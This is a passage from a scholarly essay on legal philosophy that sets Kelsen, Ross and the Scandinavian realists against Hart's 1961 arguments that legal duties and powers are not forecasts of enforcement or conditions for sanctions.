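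A single norm can also stay valid for a long time without anyone obeying or applying it. Kelsen thought it would eventually lapse through contrary custom (desuetude). Holmes's unenforceable beer statute would therefore be valid law when parliament passed it, but might cease to be law if drinkers ignored it for many years.

For a general theory of powers, this means that enforcement matters much more to the system as a whole than to the individual case. Kelsen also thought that norms everyone always followed would be pointless, because they would tell people to do what they do anyway. In his view, a legal order can exist only while behaviour agrees with it to a degree between a minimum and a maximum. He did not say where either limit lies.

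### The chain of officials

Kelsen's reduction has a problem with the word "ought". In his theory, a person has a duty to avoid some conduct if an official ought to impose a sanction for it. We would expect the official to have a duty to impose that sanction, but by Kelsen's definition he has one only if a second official ought to sanction him for failing to act. The second official likewise has a duty only if a third ought to sanction her, and so on. Since the number of officials is finite, the chain must end, as Tusseau shows, with someone whom nobody ought to sanction for doing nothing.

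That last official cannot have a duty to act. Kelsen accepted this and said that the last norm merely empowers the official to impose the sanction. In 1960 he explained that the "ought" in a legal norm can express a command, a permission or an authorization. According to *Empowerment*, Kelsen had already begun to treat the norm about sanctions as an empowering one in the mid-1930s.

This is a problem for explaining powers in terms of duties. Kelsen first treated the owner's power as part of a norm about what officials ought to do, but at the end of the chain "ought to" means "has the power to". The legal philosopher Stanley Paulson, whom Tusseau cites, concludes that empowerment is the most basic notion in Kelsen's theory and that duty derives from it.

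Orunesu and Rodríguez discuss a separate problem with the if-clause itself. Kelsen defined an illegal act as the conduct of the person the sanction is directed against (with some adjustments for cases where relatives are punished for someone's wrong). But a sanction may depend on several things that the same person did. Under the Argentine penal code, a person is punished for a bad cheque only if they hand over a cheque without the funds to cover it and then fail to pay within twenty-four hours of hearing about the problem. Kelsen's definition leaves unclear whether the crime is handing over the cheque, failing to pay, or both.

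The deed raises the same problem more sharply. Suppose the owner signs the house over to A and then refuses to leave, and a bailiff carries her out. Her signature and her refusal are both her own acts, and both appear in Kelsen's if-clause, but only the refusal is a wrong. To say so, we seem to need a separate rule that she must leave, a kind of rule Kelsen considered superfluous. This objection seems serious to me, and it differs from Hart's later complaint that the if-clause obscures what powers are for.

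The Argentine philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin added that nobody has explained where a complete norm ends. If every rule that bears on the bailiff's visit belongs in the if-clause, it may have to contain much of the constitution, the law of property and the rules of court procedure. In his revised theory of 1960, Kelsen treated such rules as "dependent" norms, which count as legal because of their connection to norms that provide for force. Alchourrón and Bulygin thought this was an improvement. But it means that no single feature makes every norm legal, so the connection to force has to be a feature of the legal system.

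Kelsen later conceded more. He opens his last book, published after his death, by saying that norms not only command but also empower, permit and repeal. In places he still argues that to empower a legislature is indirectly to command citizens to obey its statutes, but elsewhere he treats a power-conferring norm as a norm in its own right. Tusseau attributes the change partly to Kelsen's pupil Adolf Merkl, who had described law as a series of steps from constitution to statute to judgment. At each step, someone must make a decision that the higher norms do not fully settle. If a judge's ruling cannot be deduced from the statute, we need norms that specify whose decisions count.

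### Ross and the judge's reasoning

Some Scandinavian writers denied that legal powers exist, which left nothing to reduce. Sherbaniuk, in *Scandinavian Realism*, says they all wanted to rid law of metaphysics and study it through observation. The Swedish philosopher Axel Hägerström, who wrote on law between 1916 and 1939, argued that no observable fact matches what people mean by ownership. State protection doesn't, because the state steps in only after someone has taken the thing, and only if the owner can prove her title. He concluded that people who speak of rights and legal powers imagine a supernatural force. He therefore rejected the prediction theory as an account of what these words mean, but he didn't think they referred to anything else.

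His follower Karl Olivecrona, in *Law as Fact* (1939), also considered legal powers imaginary, but he wanted to know why talk of them is so effective. People have learned to respond to texts that parliament issues in the proper form. He thought a legislator's real power consists in access to this psychological mechanism. An owner who signs a deed uses the same sort of habit on a smaller scale.

In *On Law and Justice* (Danish 1953, English 1958), the Danish jurist Alf Ross combined Kelsen's account of norms with a theory of prediction. Like Kelsen, he held that legal norms are addressed to officials, especially courts. A statute may say that someone who accepts a bill of exchange (a written order to pay) undertakes to pay it. Ross read this as an instruction to judges to order payment from anyone who has accepted such a bill and not paid it.

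Rules that confer powers, which Ross called norms of competence, are also instructions to judges, but indirect ones. Under a rule on legislation, judges must treat as binding whatever parliament enacts by the right procedure. Likewise, under the rule on deeds, they must decide disputes about the house in A's favour once the owner has signed in the right way.

According to Ross, a scholar who states that a rule is part of Danish law is predicting that the rule will form part of the reasoning behind a court's judgment, if a suitable case comes up and the law has not changed in the meantime. The English translation misleadingly calls such a rule "valid law", when the Danish expression is closer to "law in force". *This cannot be its meaning in the mouth of the judge* (2015) argues for a new translation of the whole book. Millard, writing on Ross, points out that a realist who treats law as a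 set of facts cannot use the same concept of validity as someone who studies norms as ideal entities.

Ross compared the legal scholar to a spectator at a chess match. Someone who only recorded the movements of the pieces could find regularities, but would not know which were rules and which were habits or good strategy. To understand the game, the spectator has to grasp that the players feel bound by certain rules. For the same reason, Ross thought we can predict judges' decisions well only by considering the norms they feel bound by.

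This gives Ross an answer to the bribery problem. If A has bribed the judge, Corbin's formula correctly predicts that A will win. Ross predicts whether the rule on deeds will guide the judge, and here it will not. He can also account for the undetected murder, because he predicts what happens if a case reaches court.

What Ross predicts is a good deal richer than enforcement, however. It includes a judge's sense that she ought to decide for A, and her reason for thinking so. The "ought" that Kelsen placed in the norm is still there in Ross's account, as the content of a judge's attitude. A critic could say that Ross has not reduced legal powers to physical events at all. He might answer that attitudes are facts about people and that he never promised to explain law without them. (Hart's dispute with Ross was about whether a judge who calls a rule valid could be making such a forecast.)

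Ross also explained why lawyers use words such as "ownership" if those words refer to nothing. In his essay "Tû-Tû", published in English in 1957, he imagined islanders who believe that anyone who eats the chief's food becomes "tû-tû" and must undergo a purification ceremony. The word refers to nothing, and the islanders could drop it and still follow the rule that anyone who eats the chief's food must undergo the ceremony. Ross thought "ownership" works in much the same way, as a link between certain facts and certain legal consequences.

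The link reduces the number of rules lawyers need. Suppose there are p ways of becoming an owner, such as buying or inheriting, and n consequences of being one. Without the word "ownership", lawyers would need a separate rule to connect each way with each consequence, or p × n rules. With it, they need p rules on how to become an owner and n rules on what follows, or p + n. For five ways and ten consequences, that is fifteen rules instead of fifty. If parliament then allows electronic deeds, it needs to add one rule instead of ten.

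The saving shows how a legal term can be indispensable in practice without naming anything observable. It does not prove that ownership is only the link, because a word for something real could save just as many rules. The saving also helps explain what a deed does. Orunesu and Rodríguez hold that a legal power needs at least two kinds of rule, one that settles what counts as a valid deed and another that attaches duties or permissions to valid deeds. They think the first kind defines something and does not instruct anyone, so Ross was wrong to turn it into an instruction to judges.

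Ross later moved towards this view. Tusseau (2014), in *La théorie des normes de compétence d'Alf Ross*, credits him with analysing norms of competence as constitutive rules before the philosopher John Searle made the term famous. A constitutive rule makes an activity possible, as the rules of chess make castling possible. Tusseau argues, against many commentators, that this analysis did not contradict Ross's realism.

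| Theory | What a legal power comes to | The owner's deed to A |
|---|---|---|
| Corbin, 1919 | A forecast that an act will change other forecasts about officials | Signing makes it likely that officials would remove B if A complained |
| Llewellyn, Frank and Cohen, 1930s | What courts do, or a guess at what they will decide | The gift is as good as a court's treatment of it |
| Kelsen, for most of his career | The ability to fulfil a condition under which officials ought to use force | Signing is one condition under which an official ought to remove B |
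| Kelsen, in part of his last book | What a separate kind of norm confers, with no further reduction | A norm empowers the owner to make the gift |
| Hägerström, 1916 to 1939 | An imagined supernatural force | Signing transfers nothing real |
| Olivecrona, 1939 | An imagined power, with real effects through people's habits of response | People have learned to treat A as the owner after such a signature |
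| Ross, 1950s | An indirect instruction to courts, in force if they will probably reason from it | Judges will probably treat the signature as a reason to decide for A |

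## Hart in 1961 on why an obligation is not a forecast of punishment

H. L. A. Hart opened *The Concept of Law* (1961) with a string of startling remarks about law by Holmes, Llewellyn, Kelsen and others. He did not think these writers were foolish. In Hart's *Persistent Questions*, the first chapter, he called the remarks "great exaggerations of some truths about law", and he agreed that predictable punishment is an important aspect of legal rules. But he denied that a duty consists in the prospect of punishment. His arguments for this are in chapters I, V, VI and VII, and they mostly concern duties. (He had a separate argument about powers, based on nullity. Page numbers are those of the third edition, from 2012.)

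### The gunman and the fugitive

A gunman orders B to hand over his money and threatens to shoot him if he refuses. Austin's theory implies that this is a simple example of a duty, since B will probably suffer if he does not comply. Hart replied in *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules* (chapter V of the book, pp. 82–83) that we would say B "was obliged" to hand over the money, but not that he "had an obligation" to do so.

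Hart thought that saying a gunman's victim "was obliged" to hand over his money mainly describes the victim's beliefs and motives. He expected harm and paid to avoid it. The phrase would not fit if the gunman had only threatened to pinch him, or if he had no good grounds for taking the threat seriously. It also normally implies that he did hand over the money. By contrast, a man can have an obligation to report for military service even if he feels sure that nobody will catch him, and whether or not he reports.

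An editorial note in the third edition says that Hart's point about usage is open to doubt, and cites a 1973 article by Edgar Page. A more serious reply is that prediction theorists were not talking about anyone's beliefs. Hart himself noted on page 83 that Austin defined duty by the actual chance of harm, so the contrast between the two phrases is a weak objection to Austin's definition.

The gunman example shows that a high chance of harm is not enough to create a duty. A prediction theorist can answer that only harm from officials counts, but must then explain who the officials are. Alschuler's example of law students who capture a town illustrates this problem.

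In chapter VII, *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, Hart argued that people who understood decisions and predictions, but not rules, could not tell a court's decision from a private person's (p. 136). A court is an office that different people hold in turn, and it takes a rule to make each new holder's decisions authoritative. A habit of obedience cannot replace that rule, as a reductionist might suggest, because on a new judge's first morning nobody has had a chance to form the habit of obeying her. We can still predict that the bailiff will carry out her first order, but mainly because we know that he accepts a rule about who the judge is.

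This objection counts against the existence claim, that a duty is nothing more than predicted enforcement. If someone can be an official only because of rules, those rules cannot be mere predictions of what officials will do. Hart admitted on page 137 that the sceptics may never have meant to deny that such rules exist. They could limit their theory to the duties and powers of private people, but it would then not explain the powers of judges and legislatures. The objection does not refute the matching claim, because an observer can identify the judge by whatever signs the bailiff uses.

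Hart's simplest objection, on page 84, concerns a man who has a duty to report for military service but has no chance of suffering for disobeying, because he has fled the country or has bribed the police or the court. If "he has an obligation" meant "he is likely to suffer if he disobeys", it would be a contradiction to say that he has an obligation but will certainly get away with it. But people often say such things, and others understand them.

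Austin's "smallest chance" of harm does not help here, because the chance is zero. The conditional forecast that deals with the murder in the alley works fairly well for the man abroad, whom a court would convict if he came home, but less well for the man who has bribed the court. To get the right result there, we have to ask what the judge would do if he decided honestly, which seems to mean according to law. A prediction theorist who instead listed the things that must not influence the judge, such as bribes, threats and friendship with the accused, would already have to know something about how judges ought to decide.

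Hart presented this as a point about contradiction, so it bears most directly on meaning, like Moore's test for definitions of "good". But it also defeats the simple version of the existence claim. If a man can have a duty with no chance of being punished, the duty cannot be the same thing as the chance. The fugitive is only an exception to the matching claim, and Hart agreed that in a normal legal system an offender usually risks punishment.

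### A breach as a reason to punish

Hart's "fundamental objection", also on page 84, is that prediction theorists overlook how people use rules to justify what they do. When someone breaks a rule, we can predict that others will react with hostility or that a court will punish the offender. But the breach is also a reason for them to do so. In chapter I, Hart pointed out that a judge who punishes an offender takes the rule as her guide and the breach as her justification. The likelihood that she and other judges will punish such people is irrelevant to her purposes. The same is true when someone reproves a man for wearing a hat in church, although no court is involved.

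Suppose a judge tells B, "I am making you pay because you broke your duty to stay out of A's house." If a duty is only a forecast of what courts will do, she means that she is making him pay because he did something courts were likely to make him pay for. That may be true, but it does not justify her order. If every judge reasoned only in this way, none would have a reason to impose the penalty.

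The best reply came from the Scandinavian realists, who had made much the same criticism of the predictive account. In Hart's description (pp. 11–12), they asked what a rule could contain besides regular behaviour and predictable punishment. They found only strong feelings of compulsion, which people mistake for something outside themselves that binds them.

Hart answered on page 88 with the example of a hardened swindler who leaves without paying his rent. The swindler feels no pressure to pay but still has an obligation to, so a duty does not depend on the feelings of the person who has it. The realists could reply that the feelings of landlords and judges matter more. Hart's broader answer was that to accept a rule is to use it as a standard, for example by criticizing people who break it and admitting that you deserve criticism when you break it yourself. Someone can do this without any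 special feeling, and we need not suppose that the rule is an invisible object.

The objection defeats the meaning claim, because a judge who cites a breach as her reason is not making a forecast. It is less clear whether it also defeats the existence claim. If officials punish people for breaching their duties, then duties seem to help explain the punishment, and the prospect of punishment cannot explain itself. A reductionist can answer that the officials' belief in a duty explains the punishment, whether or not the belief is true. But if officials believe only a forecast about their own conduct, that belief gives them no reason to make the forecast come true. The reductionist therefore has to admit that officials have some idea of duty that is not predictive, even if nothing in the world corresponds to it, a position closer to Hägerström's than to Holmes's.

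The objection does not weaken the matching claim. In chapter VII (p. 147), Hart compared predicting a court's decision with predicting that chess players will move the bishop diagonally. Both predictions are reliable because the judges and players treat the rules as standards.

### The judge and the scorer

A judge deciding whether the owner's deed gave the house to A wants to know what the law is. Telling her that the law is whatever she will decide would not help her. In chapter VI, *The Foundations of a Legal System*, Hart argued that when a judge calls a rule valid, her statement is "not a prophecy of but part of the reason for" her decision (p. 105).

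A trial judge could try to predict what an appeal court would do, but the judges of the highest court have no higher court to predict. Grey's reading of Holmes avoids this objection, but only by giving up prediction as a general theory of law. A more radical sceptic might say that judges talk about rules only to disguise their free choices. The sceptic might add that the highest court's decision stands even if everyone thinks it was wrong, so perhaps the law is whatever that court says it is.

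Hart answered this sceptic in chapter VII, on pages 142 to 145, by comparing the court to the scorer in a game. Suppose some cricketers have been keeping score among themselves and then appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. In one sense, the score is now whatever the scorer says. But he still has a duty to apply the scoring rule, and he can get it wrong, for example by recording a run when the batsman has not moved. A player who works out the score for himself is applying the same rule without any authority, not trying to guess what the scorer will say.

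Hart contrasted cricket with a game he called "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is the scorer's choice. Players of that game could only predict the score, and the scorer could never be wrong. Cricket would turn into this game if scorers ignored the scoring rule often enough and the players put up with it. Judges could transform a legal system in a similar way, but Hart thought this possibility did not show that they had already done so.

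Hart admitted that the prediction theory is more plausible for private people's statements about the law. A lawyer who has called a deed valid will often withdraw the statement if a court decides otherwise, just as people withdraw a forecast that turns out to be false. But a cricketer also accepts the scorer's ruling, and he does so because the ruling is final, not because he made a bad prediction.

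The argument about the judge's own statements refutes the claim that "duty" always means a forecast, but by itself it does not refute the existence claim. Similarly, the market price of a house may be nothing more than what buyers would pay for it, even though a buyer deciding how much to offer is not predicting her own offer. The comparison with the scorer goes further, because if the law were nothing more than what the highest court will decide, that court could never make a legal mistake. A sceptic can accept this conclusion, but must then also deny any difference between an ordinary constitution and one that tells the judges to do whatever they like.

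### Four ways to look at a red light

Hart thought that prediction theorists had gone wrong by leaving out the internal point of view. This is the attitude of people who accept a rule as a standard and use it to guide their own conduct and criticize other people's. His notes credit John Dickinson with drawing a similar contrast in 1931, in different words. Later writers have often misunderstood the idea. Shapiro, in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006), tries to clear up the confusion by distinguishing people who have to decide how to respond to the law from people who only study it. He then divides each group in two. Hart's example of a traffic light can illustrate all four positions:

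- One driver stops because the light is red, and thinks that other drivers ought to stop too. She accepts the rule, so she takes the internal point of view.
- Another driver stops only when he thinks he might get a fine. He is Holmes's bad man, who has to decide what to do but does not accept the rule.
- A sociologist standing on the corner reports that drivers in this town regard a red light as a reason to stop. She describes their attitude without necessarily sharing it.
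- Her colleague records only behaviour. He notes that traffic usually stops when the light turns red, and that drivers who keep going sometimes get fined. To him the light is a sign of what will happen next, as clouds are a sign of rain.

Hart used the word "external" for the last three positions, which helps to explain the confusion. He called the last one the "extreme" external point of view. An observer who takes it may predict a good deal and stay out of trouble, but Hart argued on page 89 that such an observer cannot describe what he sees in terms of rules or duties. The sociologist who reports attitudes can, and according to Shapiro, this is Hart's position as a theorist.

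A common error is to treat the internal point of view as the view of any insider. Shapiro finds this reading in Gerald Postema and in Stephen Perry, who has also defended Holmes against Hart. Shapiro objects that Holmes's bad man is an insider too, since he lives under the law and has to decide what to do about it. Hart complained that theories like Holmes's define the internal point of view out of existence. This complaint would make no sense if the phrase covered every insider, because Holmes built his account of law around the bad man's view.

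In Hart's view, people can accept a rule without approving of it morally, though some readers assume otherwise. He said on page 203 that they may accept it out of long-term self-interest, concern for others, unthinking tradition or a wish to do what everyone else does. In a postscript first published in 1994, he added that they may even realize that the rule is morally objectionable. Shapiro gives the example of a judge who applies the law simply to collect her pay.

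This makes it harder to distinguish the judge from the bad man, because both may act out of self-interest. Shapiro answers that accepting a rule means committing oneself to follow it, to criticize people who break it, not to object to such criticism from others, and to use words such as "ought" and "wrong" when criticizing. The judge who works for her salary can do all of this. The bad man obeys when it suits him, but he doesn't use the rule to judge anyone's conduct. On this account, an observer could in principle find out who accepts a rule by watching and listening for long enough, but not by counting fines alone.

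### What the internal point of view does in Hart's theory

Shapiro identifies four roles for the internal point of view in Hart's theory. The most modest is to describe a motive. Some people obey the law to avoid punishment, but others obey because they want to do what it requires. On page 40, Hart mentions a "puzzled man" who is willing to do his duty if somebody tells him what it is. This point would not refute a prediction theory on its own, because Austin or Holmes could admit that such people exist and say that their motives have no place in a definition of law.

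The internal point of view also helps to determine whether a rule exists. Hart contrasted going to the cinema every week, which may be only a habit, with taking off one's hat in church. In Shapiro's reading, a social rule exists when members of a group regularly behave in a certain way and accept that behaviour as a standard. A legal rule, such as one against jaywalking, can exist even if everyone ignores it, as long as it passes the tests that officials accept for identifying the law. Hart called the rule containing these tests the rule of recognition. Even if all ordinary citizens are bad men, officials must take the internal point of view towards this rule.

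This is Hart's most direct challenge to the existence claim. If he is right, a duty exists partly because officials accept certain standards. The likelihood that they will punish a breach results from that acceptance, and the duty cannot consist only of that likelihood.

Hart may, however, have replaced the reduction to predicted enforcement with another reduction. Shapiro takes him to hold that a social rule is just a social practice, made up of behaviour and attitudes. Adams (2021), in *Practice and Theory in The Concept of Law*, argues that Hart had no such theory and only wanted to remind readers how following a rule differs from having a habit. Adams agrees with Hart's critics that a practice can exist without a rule. Most people stand back from the kerb before crossing a busy road, for example, but no rule requires it. He also points out that Hart allowed a legal rule to be valid even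 if people did not follow it. On both readings Hart rejected the reduction to predicted enforcement, but only Adams's reading commits him to rejecting the broader reduction of rules to practices as well.

The third use Shapiro identifies for the internal point of view is to make sense of how people think about law. People do not normally treat their habits as standards. Someone who habitually says "um", for example, does not criticize himself for saying it too rarely. If people had only habits of obedience and a fear of punishment, they could not coherently think that a ruler had a right to their obedience or that they had a duty to obey. Shapiro considers this more damaging to Austin than the point about motives. But the argument concerns what people think, and they could be mistaken. Jules Coleman and Brian Leiter object that a rule does not become a reason because most people treat it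 as one. Shapiro agrees, but replies that Hart was not trying to show that anyone really has a reason to obey the law.

The fourth job is to explain what legal statements mean. In chapter VI (p. 102), Hart distinguished internal statements, such as "It is the law that…", from external ones, such as "In England they recognize as law whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts". An external statement reports a fact about a group. According to Shapiro, someone who makes an internal statement expresses her acceptance of the tests for valid law and her judgment that a particular rule passes them. He compares this to an umpire calling "Out!".

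Hart's theory of meaning allowed him to deny that legal statements are forecasts without claiming that they describe some mysterious property. Shapiro thinks there may be other ways to do this, and that Hart's critique does not depend on his theory of meaning. It is enough that people typically express approval or condemnation when they talk about legal duties, which they could not do if they were only predicting punishments.

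### What Hart conceded about enforcement

Hart said in chapter V, on page 86, that we speak of "obligation" when people insistently demand conformity to a rule and put great pressure on those who break it. This is why the rules of grammar and etiquette do not usually impose obligations. He expected prediction theorists to ask how much his view differed from theirs, and answered on page 88 that someone who says a person has an obligation takes this pressure for granted and uses the statement to apply a rule to that person's case.

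Hart also conceded on page 84 that, at least within a national legal system, there may be little point in talking about a particular person's obligations unless offenders are generally likely to face sanctions. Similarly, someone who says "He is out" in cricket presupposes that the players, the umpire and the scorer will probably take the usual steps, but is not asserting that they will.

Hart extended this idea to validity in chapter VI (pages 103–104). He held that someone who calls a rule valid normally presupposes that the legal system is generally effective. By "effective" he meant mainly that people obey the rules, which is different from officials punishing those who don't. A very law-abiding community could have an effective legal system and little need for punishment.

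Hart gave two examples to show that presupposing a legal system's effectiveness is not the same as asserting it. A teacher of Roman law may discuss which rules are valid as if the Roman system were still working. A White Russian, an exile opposed to the Bolshevik revolution, may claim property under tsarist inheritance law. We understand both statements, even though no court will act on them and they would be obviously false as forecasts.

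Hart made a considerable concession about whole legal systems when he said that if people disregarded the rules completely and for long enough, the system would cease to be the legal system of that group. Like Kelsen, he made general effectiveness a condition for a legal system to exist, but did not require officials to enforce every valid rule. This supports the matching claim for ordinary cases in a working system, but does not guarantee that it holds in a particular case. Someone who inferred duties from enforcement one case at a time would be wrong whenever the accused had bribed the court.

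### Ross's reply

Hart had first made his objection about the judge in 1959, in a review of the English translation of Ross's *On Law and Justice*. Ross took "valid law" to mean a forecast of a court's reasoning, but Hart wrote that this "cannot be" its meaning "in the mouth of a judge". A judge who calls a rule valid is recognizing that it meets certain accepted criteria.

In 1962, Ross reviewed *The Concept of Law* in the *Yale Law Journal*. He complained that Hart had distorted his theory, but he blamed the translation and held that he and Hart largely agreed. Jakob Holtermann defends Ross in *This cannot be its meaning in the mouth of the judge*. He explains that Ross used two Danish words, "gældende" for law in force and "gyldig" for law that is valid in the sense a judge has in mind, and that the translator rendered both as "valid". Ross intended his predictive definition only for "gældende",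 as a legal scholar ought to use it to make scientific statements. The translator also left out the word "scientific" from a sentence in which Ross said this.

Holtermann concludes that when a scholar calls a rule "gældende", she predicts that judges will act on it because they consider it "gyldig". Her forecast depends on the judges using a non-predictive idea of validity, much as Hart's forecast about the bishop depends on the chess players accepting a rule. Ross's scholar resembles the sociologist who reports what drivers think about red lights, rather than the one who only records what they do. Holtermann still partly blames Hart, because he thinks a careful reader of the translation could have seen this. Svein Eng also argues, in *Lost in the System or Lost in Translation?* (2011), that the two theories have much in common and that Hart's emphasis on the internal point of view does not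 make them incompatible.

Hart and Ross still disagreed about whether judges are mistaken when they think a rule is correct or binding in this further sense. According to Holtermann, Ross believed that they are. Hart thought that a judge need not be mistaken, because she is applying a standard that she and her colleagues accept.

Hart and Ross also disagreed about legal scholarship. Ross wanted scholars to make forecasts they could test against what courts do. Hart could treat a legal textbook writer like the cricketer who works out the score for himself, applying the same rules as the court but without its authority. Hart was right that judges do not mean to make predictions when they state the law, but Ross had not claimed that they do. A foreign observer can still find out what Danish law is by predicting how Danish judges will reason.

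## Hart in 1961 on why a power is not a condition for a sanction

Under section 9 of the English Wills Act of 1837, a will needs two witnesses. If a man signs his will in front of only one, it has no legal effect, but nobody fines him. Hart used this example in chapter III of *The Concept of Law*, "The Variety of Laws", against theories that explain all law by sanctions. A rule of criminal law amounts to "Do this whether you wish to or not", whereas the rule on wills only sets out how to do something people may or may not want to do.

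Some defenders of sanction theories called the invalidity of the will a kind of punishment. Others treated the rule on witnesses as part of a longer rule that imposes a duty. Hart rejected both ideas on pages 33 to 42, for different reasons.

### Nullity as a punishment

Invalidity can hurt people. A woman who relies on a written promise may find that no court will enforce it because the document has no seal and she gave nothing in return. A follower of Austin could say that the law threatens her with this disappointment to make her use the right form, much as it threatens thieves with prison.

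Hart first mentioned some objections that he considered minor, such as that nullity is not always a harm. A youth sued over a contract may be delighted to learn that he was too young to make one. Hart thought it more important that the law is not meant to stop people from making informal promises to each other, even though it doesn't enforce them. Nor do parliaments require a majority for a bill in order to deter members from losing votes. Hart compared treating nullity as a sanction to thinking that the scoring rules of football exist to eliminate every move except kicking a goal, when eliminating those moves would end the game.

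Hart's best argument is that nullity, unlike a penalty, cannot be removed while leaving the rule in place. Without the penalty for assault, "do not assault people" would still be a standard that people could follow and use to criticize each other. But if a will with one witness were valid, nothing would remain of the rule requiring two. Similarly, there could be no rule about scoring goals if a team could score without getting the ball between the posts.

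If a legislature fined people who used only one witness but still upheld their wills, it would be imposing a duty with a penalty, which is a different rule from the one in the Wills Act. The Spanish Jesuit Francisco Suárez had already separated invalidity from prohibition in his 1612 treatise on laws. He observed that some forbidden marriages are valid, and that a will without the required formalities is void although making it is no sin. Unlike Hart, he called the rules on valid acts "invalidating laws", because he thought people have a natural power to make contracts and gifts, which these laws restrict.

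The subtraction argument works well against anyone who calls nullity a sanction, but a prediction theorist doesn't have to call it one. For Corbin, a void act is one that leaves predictions about officials unchanged. If courts gave effect to wills with one witness as readily as to wills with two, he would also conclude that there was no two-witness rule. Holmes could also dispute the other half of the test. Since he defined a legal duty as a prediction of harm, he could say that the standard that remains without the penalty is a moral one. Hart foresaw this reply and answered that we can still describe the prohibition separately from its penalty, but cannot describe the rule on wills separately from nullity.

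Hart overstated his case about the purpose of nullity. Kramer, in *Hart on Legal Powers as Legal Competences*, points out that a law may invalidate contracts with children or people of unsound mind partly to deter others from exploiting them. Hart needed to claim only that many conditions of validity have no such purpose.

Stith (2008), in *Punishment, Invalidation, and Nonvalidation*, goes further, arguing that nullity can restrict the holder of a power more tightly than punishment does. Suppose a captain wants to stop a sergeant from sending an exhausted private on a hike. If the captain forbids the order on pain of punishment, the sergeant can still give it, and the private must march. If the captain instead takes away the sergeant's power to order the hike, the private can stay in bed. Stith notes that Hart wrote, later in the book, that a constitution can restrict a legislature by imposing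 "not legal duties but legal disabilities".

This does not make nullity a sanction, since nobody punishes the sergeant. Stith says that the sergeant can no longer create the duty, but he can still shout the order, and a private who hasn't heard of the captain's decision will probably march. Stith accepts that nullity is an effective control only where people know that they may refuse.

### The will inside an if-clause

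Kelsen had treated the rules on deeds, wills and parliaments as conditions in longer norms about what officials ought to do. Hart showed how this works for the two-witness rule. An executor is the person responsible for carrying out a will, and the complete law would run roughly like this:

*If a will with two witnesses contains these legacies, and if the executor refuses to pay them, then courts must apply sanctions to the executor.*

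In a milder version, which Kramer attributes to Jeremy Bentham, laws can also be addressed to ordinary people. Under such a law, if a will has two witnesses, the executor must carry it out or face a penalty. In both versions, the power to make a will is only the ability to make part of an if-clause true.

Hart called this "a formidable and interesting theory", but he objected in *The Variety of Laws* that it hides what people do with rules. As Kramer stresses, he did not object to its logic.

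Hart began with the criminal law. Most people find out roughly what it requires and comply without meeting an official, and courts step in only when this has failed. If we rewrite the criminal law as instructions to courts, we lose the difference between a tax and a fine, because only a fine presupposes that the payer has broken a rule. He admitted that the line can blur. Governments tax some activities to discourage them, and when inflation has made a fine trivial, people may pay it cheerfully and stop taking the rule seriously.

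Defenders of the rewriting said that it sets out everything the bad man wants to know. Hart asked why the law should be less concerned with the "puzzled man", who only wants to know his duty, or with a man who wants to arrange his affairs and needs to know how. The last man is the most relevant to powers, because when he calls in two neighbours to watch him sign his will, he is neither performing a duty nor avoiding a punishment.

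Hart then imagined a theorist who claims that all the rules of cricket are really directions to officials. On this view, the rule about runs directs the scorer to write down a run, and the rule about catches directs the umpire to send the batsman off. The scorer could apply this version without mistakes, but it would hide how the players use the rules to decide what to do. Hart thought we can likewise understand private powers only from the point of view of the people who exercise them. Someone who can make contracts and wills is a "private legislator" and also has duties.

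MacCormick held that the rule on promising is simply a rule that imposes an obligation if a person has said certain words. Kramer replies that someone who has promised nothing has no obligation yet, only a liability, in Hohfeld's sense, to acquire one. He adds that people can have powers to create permissions or immunities, which a rule about conditional obligations would not cover.

### Whether an objection about use can defeat the reduction

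Hart's objection to the if-clause counts against the meaning claim, because a man can understand that he has the power to make a will without thinking about what courts must do to executors. Similarly, if a railway published its instructions to drivers instead of a timetable, they would serve passengers very badly, although a patient passenger could still work out from them when the next train leaves.

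Hart wanted the stronger conclusion that the rules themselves differ in character. He pointed out that people think of them, talk about them, use them and value them differently, and asked what other test there could be. A reductionist can propose one: whether the original rule and the rewritten one ever differ on who can do what. If they never do, the rewritten rule leaves out something about people's purposes but still describes every power correctly. So Hart's objection does not count against the matching claim, and it counts against the existence claim only if the way people use a rule is part of what makes it confer a power, which Hart believed and a reductionist will deny.

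However, the rewriting helps a prediction theorist less than it seems to. Both versions of the rule on wills still say that somebody "must" do something, so they explain powers in terms of duties and leave the duties unexplained. If we change "courts must apply sanctions" to "courts will probably apply sanctions", the problem of Hart's fugitive returns, for example with an executor who has fled abroad with the money.

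### Who counts as a court

A forecast of what courts will do is of no use to someone who cannot tell which people count as courts. In *Bentham on Legal Powers*, Hart (1972) takes from Bentham a distinction between classes whose members are determined by natural events, such as pigs or men aged twenty-one, and classes whose members somebody chooses, such as High Court judges. An observer can find the pigs in a field by looking, but a woman is a judge only because someone with the power to appoint judges appointed her.

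Treating powers as predictions leads to a regress. Suppose an owner's power to give A her house is a forecast of what a judge would do. The judge is a judge because a minister had the power to appoint her. If the minister's power is also a forecast, it must be something like a forecast that bailiffs will carry out the orders of whoever he appoints. But the bailiffs are officials because someone had the power to appoint them, and explaining that power requires another forecast. A prediction theorist must continue forever, argue in a circle, or identify some officials without relying on anyone's power to appoint them.

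The obvious solution is to look at whom people obey. An observer might notice that when someone in a robe signs a paper, men in uniform remove people from houses and hardly anybody resists. She could then call the people in robes judges, regardless of who appointed them.

A usurper is a good test of this solution. Suppose a colonel seizes a province and replaces the judges with his own officers. The bailiffs obey at once because they want to keep their jobs. One of the officers awards A's house to B, who moves in. If being obeyed makes someone a judge, the officer is a judge and B has won a valid judgment. But lawyers loyal to the old constitution will say that the officer is an impostor and the house still belongs to A.

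If the colonel's regime lasts for thirty years, lawyers will probably come to treat its judgments as law, as Kelsen's theory would suggest. If it collapses within a month, the old judges may return and evict B. The test of obedience works fairly well for settled regimes, but during that first month the result depends on how far ahead the observer looks. The test also doesn't capture the dispute between A and B, who both know that the bailiffs obey the officer but disagree about whether he had the authority to decide.

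### A judge who exceeds his jurisdiction

The test has a subtler problem in a country where nobody has seized power. The County Courts Act of 1959, which Hart quotes in *The Variety of Laws*, let county courts try actions to recover land only if the land's annual value for local taxation was at most £100. Suppose a county court judge tries a dispute about land worth £150 a year and orders B to leave. Neither the judge nor the parties commit an offence. In the interests of public order, the judge's decision binds the parties, and officials will enforce it until a higher court quashes it, whereas a will with one witness never has any effect.

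If we ask only whom the bailiff obeys, this judge had the power to make the order. A prediction theorist can improve the forecast by considering whether anybody will appeal. The order will probably stand if nobody does and fall if somebody does. A correct order about land worth £80 will probably stand whether or not anybody appeals.

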